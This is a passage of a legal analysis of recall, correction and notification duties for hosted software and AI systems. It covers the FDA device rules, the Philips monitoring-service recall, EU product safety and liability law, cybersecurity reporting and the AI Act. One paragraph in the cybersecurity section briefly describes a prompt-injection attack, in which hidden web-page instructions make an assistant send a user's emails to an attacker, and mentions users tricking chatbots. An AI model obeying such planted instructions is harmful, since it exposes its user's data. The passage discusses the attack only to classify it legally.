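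The current US medical device regulations, published online in the eCFR, define a removal as physically taking a device from its point of use to another place, for example for repair. A correction leaves the device where it is and covers work such as repairing, modifying, relabeling or inspecting it, as well as monitoring patients. Changing software on a server easily fits the definition of a correction.

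A device manufacturer must report a correction or removal to the FDA within ten working days of initiating it, if the purpose was to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a violation of the law that may present such a risk. A carmaker's deadline runs from when it learns of the defect. The device rule is easier to apply to hosted software, because the time of a server change is normally recorded, while when a company learned of a defect is often open to dispute. But the device deadline does not start if a manufacturer finds a fault and changes nothing, although other FDA rules require it to report deaths and serious injuries.

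Part 806 also covers corrections that a company decides not to report. The manufacturer must record each one, justify in writing the decision not to report it, and have a designated person review the reasons, according to the eCFR. The FDA can inspect these records. NHTSA, by contrast, had to write to Tesla to get comparable reasons for its 2021 update.

A second set of rules, in 21 CFR Part 7, describes how to run the recall. In the FDA's terms, a correction or removal becomes a recall when the product violates the law and the agency would otherwise take legal action. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* gives the three classes:

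| Class | What use of the device may cause | Report under Part 806 |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | Required |
| II | Temporary or medically reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Required |
| III | Harm to health is not likely | Not required, but the company keeps a record |

Companies start most device recalls voluntarily. They write to their direct customers, who must pass the notice on where necessary. The FDA calls those who receive notices "consignees", and Part 806 defines a consignee as anyone who has "received, purchased, or used" the device, so a consignee need not have bought it. The company also draws up a recall strategy, which specifies how far down the distribution chain the recall goes and how many consignees will be contacted to check that they acted, from all of them to none. The FDA reviews the strategy and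 can recommend changes, but the company need not wait for that review before starting the recall. If a company refuses to recall a device that is likely to cause serious harm, the FDA can order it to stop distribution and tell health professionals to stop using the device. The FDA can later expand that order to require a recall.

The rules exempt from reporting any change that improves a device without reducing a health risk or remedying a violation, which FDA guidance from 2014 calls an enhancement. Suppose a hosted program is meant to detect 90 percent of cases of a certain heart rhythm, and a new version detects 95 percent. The update is an enhancement if the old version did detect 90 percent. But if a fault had cut the old version to 70 percent, the same update is a correction, and the manufacturer probably has to report it. The FDA looks at what was wrong with the old version, regardless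 of what the company calls the update.

Another exemption covers "stock recovery", the correction of a device that has not left the manufacturer's direct control. It applies only if the manufacturer has not released any of the affected lot or model for sale or use. A hosted program is in use once doctors rely on its results, so the exemption does not cover it, even if the model has never left the provider's servers.

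### The recall of a cardiac-monitoring service

Philips runs a service for people who wear a heart monitor outside hospital. The monitor sends recordings to the Monitoring Service Application, software that processes them and reports cardiac events. Cardiology technicians review the events and decide which to report to the doctor who ordered the monitoring. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), one analysis step in the software was disabled, so some events received between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached a technician.

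The missed events included some serious enough that the service should have alerted the doctor, such as ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists 109 reported injuries and 2 reported deaths related to the problem. Such reports do not establish that the missed events caused the harm, but the FDA still put the recall in Class I.

Philips and its subsidiary Braemar, the manufacturer, sent letters by certified mail on 18 December 2024. MedTech Dive reported an earlier start date, 20 November, based on the FDA's database, but the database now gives the December date. The FDA's public announcement followed on 13 January 2025, and the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2025) relayed it to heart specialists. The letters went out about five months after the affected period ended and almost two and a half years after it began.

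The FDA's database lists the quantity as about 130,000 "with 41,282 customers (1 software copy used)". The 130,000 are presumably patients or prescriptions, since there was only one copy of the software. Repairing that copy restored the service for everyone. In Philips (2025), a statement published the day of the FDA's announcement, the company said the recall involved neither returning a device nor updating its software. The service was already working normally, and the recall concerned its earlier reports.

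Philips asked doctors' practices to log in to a website, acknowledge the letter and review a list of their affected patients. They could then have the old recordings reprocessed for all, some or none of these patients. For each patient they chose, Philips would post either a report of what had changed or a note that nothing had. Philips would email the practice when its reports were ready. Even if the new analysis revealed an urgent event, the company would include it in the report but not alert the practice through its usual channels.

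Philips did not contact patients itself but left that to their doctors, who also had to decide whether the new findings changed anyone's treatment. This was reasonable, because a doctor can explain whether a missed rhythm matters, while a letter from a manufacturer might only frighten people. But a patient could miss out if a practice had closed, ignored the letter or chosen "none". Under Part 806, a patient can ask the FDA for whatever a correction report contains about them, but they would first have to know the report existed.

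The Philips case is the closest precedent for recalling a served AI system's past answers. In the earlier example of the model that miscounts days, repairing the server did not help people who already had a wrong deadline. Philips could do more because it still had the recordings, knew which practice had ordered each one and could run them through the corrected software. A provider of a hosted model could do the same for business customers if it kept their requests. Correcting past answers would be harder for a chatbot used without an account, and a provider that deletes conversations quickly to protect privacy would lose the means to correct them.

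Philips described the fault as a configuration issue, and the FDA's database lists the cause as "use error". A provider of a hosted model can make a similar mistake by changing a setting, such as a filter or an instruction, without changing the model. The FDA requires a report even when a use error led to the correction, so a manufacturer could not avoid reporting by showing that its underlying program was sound.

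### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published by Lee and colleagues in 2025, matched the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices with its recall records. Of the 950 devices listed up to November 2024, 60 had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorization. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by devices that stopped working or responded late.

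Publicly traded companies made about 53 percent of the devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls. Investor pressure to launch early might explain part of this, but large companies also tend to sell more units, so faults in their devices are more likely to be found. Recalled devices were also more likely to have reached the market without clinical validation, and many AI-enabled devices can be authorized without a clinical trial.

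The study shows that device recalls reach AI products, often early. Its figure of 60 in 950, or 6.3 percent, is not an error rate for medical AI, because an AI-enabled device may be a whole scanner, a recall may concern its hardware, and faults in newer devices have had less time to appear. The study could not count faults in health software that the FDA does not regulate as a device, because no comparable recall records exist for it.

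### Health software outside device law

Whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended use, which the FDA judges mainly from the provider's claims. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision aids for health professionals from the definition. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart recordings. It must work from medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines, and support a professional's recommendations rather than replace them. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, an FDA guidance document, explains how the agency applies these conditions. The FDA revised it in January 2026, along with its guidance on low-risk wellness products.

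| Hosted tool | Position under the law and the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Shows a doctor several treatment options from clinical guidelines, with the reasons | Outside device law if it meets all the conditions |
| Gives the doctor one option because only one is clinically appropriate | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if the other conditions are met |
| Analyses heart recordings or scans | Device |
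| Warns of an emergency when the doctor has no time to check the reasons | Device |
| Encourages sleep or exercise without claiming to diagnose or treat disease | Outside device law |
| Offers patients a diagnosis or a choice of treatment | Can be a device, because the exclusion for decision aids covers only professionals |
| General chatbot that its provider does not offer for medical use | Usually outside device law |

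The second row shows the main relaxation for decision aids in 2026. Before that, the FDA expected an excluded tool to list several options, which gave developers a reason to add inferior treatments to a correct answer. That makes the change sensible, but a single answer is also easier to accept without checking.

Suppose a hosted tool recommends drug doses to doctors and shows the guideline behind each one. A change on the server makes it ignore kidney function for two years, until the provider repairs it overnight. The patients may be in as much danger as those whose heart recordings Philips's service failed to pass on. But if the tool falls within the exclusion, its provider does not have to report the repair under Part 806, list the affected patients or offer to rerun their cases. The exclusion relies on doctors to check every recommendation, which might have caught the error.

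## European product and digital-service law, 2019 to 2026

In the United States, software outside the car and medical-device laws has no general recall law, because the consumer-product statute probably covers only physical articles. The European Union's general law on dangerous consumer products does cover software, and four other EU laws may apply when a hosted model goes wrong. Some of these rules apply to products, so a provider's duties under them depend on whether it supplied one, while others apply to a service for as long as the provider runs it.

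| Rules | Apply from | What they follow | What they offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | 13 December 2024 | An item, even one supplied as part of a service | Warnings, and a remedy after a recall |
| Digital Content Directive | 1 January 2022 | A file or service that a consumer gets under a contract | A repaired service, a lower price or a way out |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Software, however the user reaches it | Compensation for injury and some other damage |
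| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026, for reporting | A device or program, with the servers it depends on | Warnings about attacks |
| NIS2 Directive | 18 October 2024 | The company that runs a service | Warnings about attacks and outages |

An EU regulation binds companies directly, while a directive takes effect through laws that each of the 27 member states has to pass. The Cyber Resilience Act is a regulation, despite its name. The AI Act is a separate law with its own recall provisions.

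### Warnings and recalls for dangerous products

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), defines a product as "any item" that consumers are likely to use, whether or not they pay for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) interpret "item" much more broadly than US courts have interpreted "article", including intangible things such as apps and software, with chatbots as an example. The guidelines also cover risks to mental health, such as depression, anxiety and poor sleep, whereas the acting chairman of the US agency has said that it deals only with physical injury. The guidelines do not bind courts, but a chatbot provider that ignored them would be taking a risk.

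The regulation covers products that consumers use while receiving a service, but not the service itself. The Commission's examples are rented bikes, gym machines and the ink in a tattoo studio. A hosted chatbot is hard to place among these because the consumer operates it herself, as she would a gym machine, but has nothing to use once the provider stops the service. The guidelines classify chatbots as products without distinguishing between an app on a phone and a model on a server.

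A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately correct it, inform consumers and notify national authorities through an online portal. It must also report, without undue delay, any accident in which the product caused death or serious harm to health. A company that sells another firm's product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, so a shop that presents a rented model as its own chatbot could have these duties too.

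The regulation defines a "recall" as a measure "aimed at achieving the return of a product", but consumers cannot return a hosted model. A provider that fixes a model on its own servers has therefore corrected the product without recalling it, and the consumer's right to a remedy depends on a recall. The duty to inform consumers is wider, because it applies whenever a product is dangerous. The notice rules also cover a "safety warning", which tells consumers what they need to know to use a product safely.

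A provider that repaired its model overnight may still owe users a warning. The duty to inform contains no exception for products that the manufacturer has already repaired, and a user who is still following the model's advice from last week about a medicine needs the warning just as much as before. However, the provider could argue that the product is now safe to use. The definition of a safety warning concerns the use of the product, and it is unclear whether acting on an old answer counts as use.

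If a notice is due, the rules on sending it suit hosted models well. The company must directly notify every affected consumer it can identify, and must use any personal data it collects from customers to do so. A provider with an email address for each account would find it hard to justify relying on a changelog. The company must reach other affected consumers through its website, social media and, where appropriate, the press.

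In the European Union, a written recall notice must carry the headline "Product safety recall", describe the hazard and tell consumers to stop using the product immediately. It must not include wording that might make the danger seem smaller, such as "voluntary", "precautionary", "in rare situations" or a statement that no accidents have been reported. This ban makes sense for a pushchair whose brake may fail, since parents who read "voluntary" may not act, but it fits AI less well. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, readers need that number to decide which old conversations to check, but a recall notice that called the fault rare would probably break the rule.

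The company must offer the consumer a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund, unless the alternatives are impossible or disproportionately expensive. If it does not finish a repair or replacement in reasonable time, the consumer can insist on a refund. US recall law gives consumers no such choice. This choice would mean little to a chatbot user, even if a repair made on the server counted as a recall. Repairing a hosted model and replacing it would have much the same effect for the user, and the minimum refund is the price paid, which is zero for a free service.

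The regulation excludes equipment on which consumers ride or travel if a service provider operates it directly as part of a transport service. A robotaxi in a company-operated fleet is excluded even without a driver, because the passenger only rides in it. A rented e-scooter is covered, since the customer operates it. The preamble gives the reason that the safety of excluded equipment must be addressed together with the safety of the service. Robotaxi passengers therefore have no right to a recall notice under this regulation. The vehicles remain subject to EU vehicle-approval law, which requires manufacturers to correct or recall dangerous vehicles, and to any permits a member state requires.

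### When a subscription gets worse

The European Union's Digital Content Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, covers digital services when a consumer pays for them or supplies personal data that the provider uses for more than running the service and meeting its legal duties. A free chatbot probably qualifies if its provider uses conversations for advertising. The directive gives no rights to business customers or to affected people who have no contract with the provider.

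The service must be in conformity, meaning that it matches the contract and has the functions, performance and security that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. A subscription must stay in conformity for as long as it runs, and the provider must supply the updates this requires and tell the consumer about them.

Suppose a subscriber pays monthly for an assistant that its provider advertises for household accounts. On 1 March the provider adds an instruction to keep answers short, and the assistant begins to skip steps and get more sums wrong. She complains on 15 March. Because the service is continuous, the provider has to prove that it was in conformity during the period in dispute. This is fair for a hosted model, because only the provider knows which instructions were running on which day.

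What she could reasonably expect is harder to settle, because the assistant also made some mistakes in February. A drop as small as the 3 percent that Anthropic measured in Claude Code would hardly breach the directive by itself. A drop from nine correct sums in ten in February to six in ten in March probably would.

The provider may first fix the service, free of charge and within a reasonable time. If it fails or refuses, she can ask for a lower price or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract. If the provider did nothing until the end of April, and the assistant was worth a quarter less to her for those two months, she would get €10 back. If it had removed the instruction a few days after her complaint, she would probably get nothing for the two weeks before she complained.

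She has further rights because the company changed the service deliberately. Under EU law, a company may change a continuing service beyond what conformity requires only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason. The company must not charge extra for the change and must inform the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must tell her reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. She can then leave free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still conforms to the contract.

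This is closer to a duty to announce model changes than anything in US recall law. Providers may well fall short of it, since the chatbot providers that Abraham and Bucknall checked do not disclose which dated version they serve. This does not prove a breach, because the directive requires notice of changes, not version numbers. But subscribers who cannot tell that the model has changed are unlikely to use their right to leave.

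None of these notices has to mention the wrong sums from March. If she underpaid a bill because of a wrong sum and had to pay a penalty, the directive would not help her recover the penalty. The directive leaves compensation for such losses to national law, according to *Digital content and services*, a guide from the consumer advice centre ECC Finland.

### Compensation for injuries

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain damage that defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The 1985 directive it replaces covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disputed whether that included software. The new directive names software as a product.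 Its preamble adds that software is a product even if the user reaches it over a network or rents it as a service, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with the new Product Liability Directive. The rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. Many states will be late. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that it applies from 9 December and expressly includes cloud services and AI. Austria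 still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

A state that misses the deadline keeps its old law for now, because a directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. Its courts must still interpret the old law in line with the directive, though only as far as the wording allows. Someone injured by a chatbot in Vienna in mid-December may therefore have a weaker claim than someone injured by one in Berlin.

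The starting date is also awkward for hosted models. A model released in 2025 stays under the old rules unless its provider modifies it substantially. The European Union then treats it as newly supplied on the date of the change. A new set of weights would probably qualify if it brought new risks, but a small change to the system instructions might not. Customers who pinned an older version could have weaker rights than those who took the current one.

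#### Is a wrong answer a defect or just information?

The preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so the contents of an e-book, for example, do not create liability. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled the same way in *Krone* (2021). A newspaper column had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

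A chatbot provider will argue that its bad medical advice is like the horseradish column. But a person wrote the column as a fixed text, while the software produces a chatbot's answer when it runs, and the preamble refers to software that causes damage "through its execution". It would also be odd for the EU to list AI providers as manufacturers and then exempt most of what a language model does. The injured person probably has the better argument, but no court has had the chance to decide the question under the new directive.

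#### Liability while the provider keeps control

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence for defects caused by software, updates or a failure to supply updates needed for safety, as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control. The ability to send updates counts as control. The provider of a hosted model has that ability until it shuts the model down, so it cannot use the defence if a later change makes the model defective.

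A manufacturer can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If the product stays under the manufacturer's control after launch, the relevant time includes the whole period of control, so research published after launch can defeat this defence. Member states that already exclude the defence may continue to do so, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will. Member states may add new exclusions only for specific categories of products and under certain conditions.

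The directive protects any natural person who suffers damage, including a child whose parent was the one using the AI system. It also covers robotaxis, even if the company that makes them never sells one. A company that makes a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and using a vehicle commercially for the first time counts as putting it into service. A pedestrian injured by a defective robotaxi can therefore claim against the company that built it, although the General Product Safety Regulation would not have entitled anyone to a notice about the defect.

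The earlier example of a talking toy is also simpler here. If the toy sends questions to a hosted model and tells a child to swallow a battery, the toymaker is liable for a defective component it chose to connect, even though the component runs on another company's servers. The model's provider can also be liable, and the child's family can claim full compensation from either company. Both companies could still raise the argument about information.

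The directive covers only death, personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and to data that people do not use for work. The preamble excludes purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination. The directive would not compensate the 20 applicants whom an office wrongly refused because a model miscounted days.

#### What a recall proves

Under EU law, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider any recall or other safety measure by a company or an authority. However, a recall should not in itself create a presumption that the product was defective, and the release of an update should not in itself show that the previous version was defective.

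These limits are sensible, because a provider might repair less if it feared that every repair would count as a confession. But they do not remove the incentive to stay quiet. A provider that emails its users about a dangerous fault gives them evidence and tells them they may have a claim. If it repairs the fault silently, most of them will never sue. Those who do can ask the court to order the provider to disclose its records if their claim is plausible, and the court must presume a defect if the provider fails to comply. Silence also delays the start of the three-year limit for bringing a claim, which begins only when the injured person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

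### Reporting of attacks and outages

The EU's cybersecurity laws come closest to a working notification system for software, with short deadlines and a duty to tell users. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or a network. Most of it applies from December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and apply to products already on the market. The duties do not extend to cars or medical devices, which have their own cybersecurity rules.

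A manufacturer must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product and any severe incident affecting the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident within a month of the fuller notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

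The manufacturer must also inform the affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them how to protect themselves. If it does not inform them in time, the national team can. This safeguard is useful for served AI systems because their users otherwise depend entirely on the provider to tell them, but the team may not know who the individual users are.

The Act covers a product together with its remote data processing if the manufacturer designed the processing software, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. A chatbot app on a phone is a product, and it is useless without the model, so the Act also covers the provider's servers. When a user opens the same chatbot in a browser, there is no separate product, and the EU treats the chatbot as a stand-alone cloud service. In the earlier toy example, the toymaker neither designed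 the rented model nor had it designed, so the model is probably not part of the toy under this Act, although it is a component under the Product Liability Directive.

Stand-alone cloud services fall under the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which imposes duties on companies whether or not they supply a product. It generally covers medium-sized and larger providers of cloud computing, including software that customers use as a service. It is debatable whether every consumer chatbot qualifies, because the directive defines cloud computing in terms of access to a shared pool of computing resources. Covered companies must report significant incidents, also with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. Where appropriate, they must also notify customers of incidents likely to disrupt the service.

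Harmful answers usually fall outside both laws. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and it requires a vulnerability to be reported only when a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. If a user asks about a dose and gets a dangerous answer, but nobody has attacked the system, the Act does not treat the model's fault as a security problem.

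Some AI faults qualify. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an assistant reads the page, follows them and sends the attacker its user's emails, the attacker has exploited a flaw in the product. It is less clear whether a fault qualifies when a user tricks a chatbot into giving instructions that its provider prohibits. The provider has not permitted this, but the user may not have gained access to any restricted data or function.

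Under NIS2, an incident is any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not an attacker caused it. A bug that showed users each other's conversations would count. A server fault that garbles a model's answers arguably compromises the integrity of the service, but this is much harder to argue when the model is running as designed and is simply wrong. Under the Commission's detailed rules of 2024, a cloud service that is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes has had a significant incident. A chatbot provider covered by those rules would have to report such an outage, but it probably would not have to report that its model had given wrong advice about doses for a month.

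## Recall and withdrawal under the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The EU's general product-safety law defines a recall as a measure to get a product back. The AI Act (European Union, 2024) uses a broader definition, under which a provider can recall a system by switching it off.

The Act's main duty to correct defects covers only high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, and does not apply until December 2027. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and form the basis of most chatbots. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026.

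### How "recall" came to include switching a system off

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act defined recall as getting an AI system returned to its provider, according to the copy kept by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The Commission probably took this definition from EU law on physical products, which used much the same wording.

In November 2021, a compromise text drafted under Slovenia's presidency of the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, expanded the definition of recall to include taking a system out of service and disabling its use (Council of the European Union, 2021). The governments' negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2022), kept the addition. Parliament's 2023 version, also archived by Digital Policy Alert, still mentioned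 only return. The final Act includes the Council's addition.

| Version | Recall | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Return to the provider | Preventing distribution, display and offer |
| Council, 2021 and 2022 | Return, taking out of service or disabling use | Preventing further supply of a system in the supply chain |
| Parliament, 2023 | Return to the provider | Preventing distribution, display and offer |
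| Final Act, 2024 | Return, taking out of service or disabling use | Preventing further supply of a system in the supply chain |

Under the 2021 wording, the provider of a hosted system could have answered a recall order by saying that its customers had nothing to return. The final wording requires the provider to cut off their access, which may take minutes. Repairing the system still does not count as a recall, because the system stays in service. A rollback is a borderline case, since the provider disables the faulty version but keeps the service running.

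The final definition of a recall covers only systems "made available to deployers", according to *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system except for personal, non-professional purposes, so the definition, read literally, excludes a chatbot that only private individuals use. The Council's 2022 text did not have this limit because it referred to "users", who included private individuals. The limit probably matters little in practice, because most large chatbots also have business customers and an authority can instead order a withdrawal, which for a hosted system stops use as well as supply.

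### What a provider must do under Article 20

Article 20 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to correct it once the provider considers, or has "reason to consider", that the system does not conform to the Act (European Commission, *Article 20*). A provider therefore cannot put off the duty by declining to decide, as a carmaker may be tempted to do.

A defect in this sense is a breach of the Act's requirements, which cover matters such as accuracy, training data, record-keeping and human oversight. A tool that is less accurate than its instructions state can be defective even if nobody could get hurt, whereas a defect under US car law must pose an unreasonable risk to safety. But a harmful output does not trigger Article 20 if the system met all the requirements at the time.

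The provider must then "immediately" bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The Act sets no deadline in days and leaves the initial choice of measure to the provider, which will usually prefer a repair. A company will struggle to act immediately if it first has to work out who can switch off a profitable product. *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems*, guidance from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on technical standards, advises organisations to decide in advance who may start a recall and end a system's deployment, and to rehearse the process.

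The provider must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, the importers and its authorised representative (the person or company that acts for a foreign provider in the EU). Article 20 makes no exception for faults already repaired, so a company that silently fixed a high-risk system, as NHTSA suspected Tesla of doing with its cars, would break this rule. But the article does not set a form or a deadline in days for the notice, or require it to describe past errors. A single sentence saying that the provider had found and corrected a problem might be enough.

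The provider has to inform the authorities only if the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then investigate the causes immediately, together with any deployer that reported the problem. It must tell the national market surveillance authority, which checks that products comply with EU law, what was wrong and what it has done about it. If an independent body certified the system, the provider must inform that body too.

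Article 20 does not require anyone to inform affected persons, such as rejected applicants. It does not mention individual users either, so a recruiter who uses an AI system depends on her employer to pass on any notice. Parliament's 2023 text defined an affected person as anyone subject to or otherwise affected by an AI system, but the final Act uses the term without defining it. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it may have nobody outside the company to inform unless a fault creates a risk.

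### Whether other articles reach the people affected

Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. It doesn't have to inform the people the system may have harmed. Deployers must tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. A job applicant should therefore know that software played a part in the employer's decision, but the employer doesn't have to tell her later if the software turns out to be faulty.

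Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authority, but the victims do not receive the report. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

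Article 73 also affects how a provider repairs a hosted system. While investigating an incident, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. Replacing a faulty version could destroy evidence, but the provider can prevent this by keeping a copy of the old version and its settings.

Article 79 comes closest to filling the gap. If an authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaches the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation also lets authorities require a company to alert the public or the "end users" at risk. A rejected applicant is not an end user, because nobody supplied the tool to her, but a public alert might reach her if the authority orders one.

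An authority can also order a recall because of missing paperwork. The European Commission's *Article 83* requires the authority to give the provider a chance to correct formal faults in a high-risk system, such as a missing registration or declaration of conformity. If the fault persists, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system's supply, or ensure its recall or withdrawal. A harmless system could therefore be taken out of service over a missing document, even though a provider that quickly repaired a harmful system would not have to recall it.

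Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system has the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer has to explain only if asked, and few people will ask about a fault they have never heard of. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to an authority, a right that the Council's 2022 text introduced.

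### A recruitment tool that rejects the wrong people

Suppose that Article 20 already applied, and a software company offered 40 employers a hosted tool for screening job applications. The company states in the instructions that the tool wrongly rejects at most 1 percent of qualified applicants. On 1 March the company changes a setting, and the tool starts to treat any career break longer than six months as a lack of experience. During March, 10,000 qualified people apply. The fault causes the tool to reject 600 of them (6 percent), mostly women who have taken parental leave. On 31 March, a recruiter notices the pattern and her employer reports it.

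The company now has reason to consider that the tool does not conform, because 6 percent is far above the stated error rate. It rolls back the setting that night, which restores conformity, so the company does not need to withdraw or recall the tool. If it could not find the cause, it would probably have to disable the tool for all 40 employers until it did.

The company must tell the employers, including those that bought access through a reseller, but Article 20 does not clearly require it to identify the 600 rejections. Philips gave doctors' practices lists of affected patients and offered to rerun their heart recordings, and this company could do something similar. Under the Act, providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The logs may not contain whole applications, but the employers probably still have those.

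The company should also tell the authorities about the fault, because rejecting so many women for having taken parental leave may be unlawful sex discrimination, which affects fundamental rights. For the same reason, it probably has to report a serious incident by 15 April. If the system had instead rejected everyone who sent their CV in a certain file format, the fault would have been harder to call a risk to fundamental rights. The company might then not have had to inform any authority, even though the 600 applicants would have lost just as much.

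The Act does not require anyone to write to the 600 applicants or reopen their applications in either case. Even if one in twenty asked for an explanation, 570 would not. Timing also matters, because an employer can still interview someone for an unfilled job in early April, but most of the jobs will be gone by June. Data-protection law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions, and discrimination law lets them sue, but they must first suspect that something went wrong. An employer that wants to avoid such claims has a reason not to tell them.

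The fault may also have come from a supplier. If the recruitment company built its tool on a rented model and the model's provider changed the model on 1 March, the company might know less about the cause than the model's provider does. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs to comply. A good contract would require the model's provider to announce changes and known faults.

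### What applies in December 2026

No provider has yet had to follow Article 20. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until August 2027 |
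| Commission's powers and fines for those models | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Article 20 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 20 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 has not been postponed. But it probably does not apply to any system yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. Authorities can already use Article 79 against other AI systems that present a risk. However, they can order a correction only if they also find a breach of the Act, and few of its requirements cover systems outside the high-risk group.

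Some high-risk systems will remain outside Article 20 after 2027. A system that reaches the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Union explains this exemption in terms of individual units of the same type and model, which suits machines better than a hosted system that changes every few weeks. New weights might well count as a significant change, but a new setting probably would not. The exemption also gives providers a reason to choose a small patch over a thorough repair, which could bring an old system under the Act.

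The ban on sexual images already requires some providers to keep correcting their systems. It covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it, and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or that is reported to it. According to the preamble, providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could be expected to have ways to track and report misuse. This is one of the few places where the EU's AI rules impose more on a provider because it still controls the system, but the provider does not have to notify the people in the images.

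### The separate rules for general-purpose models

The Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other parts, such as a chat interface. ChatGPT is therefore a system, and the model behind it is a general-purpose model.

Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 allows two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm.

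Article 55 does not require the provider to tell the businesses that use the model, or their customers, about a newly discovered fault. Article 53 requires the provider to keep documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations up to date for companies that build on it. A business might learn of the fault there, but only if it checked the documentation again.

*Article 93* empowers the European Commission to request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an official evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

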